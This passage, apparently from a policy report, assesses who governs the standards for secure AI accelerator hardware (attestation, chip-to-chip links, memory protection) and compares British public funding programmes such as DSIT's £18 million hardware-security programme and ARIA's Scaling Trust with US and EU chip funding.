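Egan (2025) argued in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August, that hardware vendors and cloud providers were developing the protocols for protecting AI workloads "with limited input from the broader security community". She said security experts should contribute in three areas: attestation and key management, secure links between chips, and protection for accelerator memory. Egan works at Deep Science Ventures and receives ARIA funding for hardware research, so she has a professional interest in opening the field to newcomers.

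Her claim can be compared with how the main organisations make decisions.

| Body or company | What it settles | Who decides | How an outsider can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI-SIG | The PCIe standard, including TDISP and IDE | Member companies | Pay for membership |
| Internet Engineering Task Force | Common formats for attestation | Open working groups that look for broad agreement | Join a mailing list, free of charge |
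| Caliptra | A shared root of trust | A committee of AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA | Sign a licence agreement, then attend meetings and contribute |
| OpenTitan | The design of a separate root-of-trust chip | A technical committee | Propose a change on GitHub |
| NIST | American guidance on releasing keys to attested machines | NIST, whose latest draft has a co-author from Intel | Comment on the draft |
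| NVIDIA | NVLink and its encryption | NVIDIA | No known public process |

Egan is largely right about who decides, since vendors and cloud companies have the final say on Caliptra, TDISP and NVLink. She is less right if she means that outsiders cannot take part, because anyone can help write the attestation formats, propose a change to OpenTitan or comment on NIST's drafts.

Openness also varies among her three areas. Attestation is the most open. Links between chips are partly open. Any company can join PCI-SIG, but NVIDIA alone controls NVLink, the link that matters most when a large model runs on several GPUs. Memory protection is the most closed, because each chip maker decides privately whether to encrypt the memory in its own package.

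Security researchers may not attend standards meetings even when the meetings are open. Standards work takes years of attendance, and universities tend to reward papers instead, while companies can pay engineers to do it full time. OpenTitan's arrangement with Fraunhofer addresses this problem best because it gives outside experts a defined role before tape-out. The Confidential Computing Consortium's small grants to two universities also help, but they fund research rather than participation in writing the protocol.

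### Public money and its conditions

Britain has the most detailed current plans. DSIT says its plan for AI hardware includes more than £1.1 billion of public and private investment. ARIA runs separate programmes, and its *Funding* lists two that accept applications at any time and review them every quarter.

| Programme | Funder | Amount | What it offers secure accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware Security R&D Programme | DSIT | £18 million | Joint work by government, industry and academia, including on memory security |
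| AI hardware innovation | DSIT | £120 million | Prototypes and testing for AI hardware in general, with at least £20 million for the Scaling Inference Lab |
| Scaling Trust | ARIA | £49.8 million | Trusted hardware is one topic in one part of the programme |
| Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity | ARIA | £20 million | Security-critical software with machine-checked proofs |
| Opportunity seeds | ARIA | Up to £500,000 per project | Early ideas within the agency's chosen research areas |

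The £18 million programme is the closest match to what Brundage and colleagues recommended. DSIT wants it to help turn research into commercial products, and mentions CHERI among Britain's strengths in the field. But £18 million is less than 2% of the plan's total, and less than a fifth of the £100 million in public funding for Digital Security by Design, which paid for much of CHERI's development. No product was on sale when the evaluation of that earlier programme ended, so the new programme is unlikely to put a new feature into a commercial accelerator unless a chip maker pays for most of the work.

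Only a small part of Scaling Trust concerns secure hardware. The programme aims to build tools that let AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, deal securely with one another. ARIA plans to fund three research centres at about £2 million to £3 million each, and one will cover "cyber-physical primitives", ways of using physical properties to establish trust. ARIA lists trusted hardware as one of three topics in that area and gives a tamper-resistant sensor as the example. Even if the centre received the full £3 million and spent it all on trusted hardware, this would be about 6% of the programme's budget. Smaller projects in the same area could add £100,000 to £300,000 each.

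ARIA's funding conditions suit software better than chips. Research projects last 6 to 18 months and may be renewed, whereas OpenTitan took about five years to reach tape-out. A team could use 18 months to write a specification, attack an existing chip or test a design on an FPGA, but it could not expect to take a new accelerator feature into production. ARIA reviews progress every quarter because AI changes so quickly. Companies and universities can both apply, alone or together. ARIA mainly funds people based in Britain and pays teams abroad only if their work would increase the programme's benefit to the country. It does not negotiate its standard terms, which could deter a large chip maker with its own rules on intellectual property.

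The American and European equivalents, the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and the EU Chips Act of 2023, are broader and support research and shared facilities for semiconductors in general. More targeted American funding has come in smaller amounts, such as the National Science Foundation's support for the Ohio State researchers who studied the H100. Ammann and Dalrymple's proposed $30 million programme to build a flexHEG prototype would be the nearest American counterpart to the British hardware-security programme.
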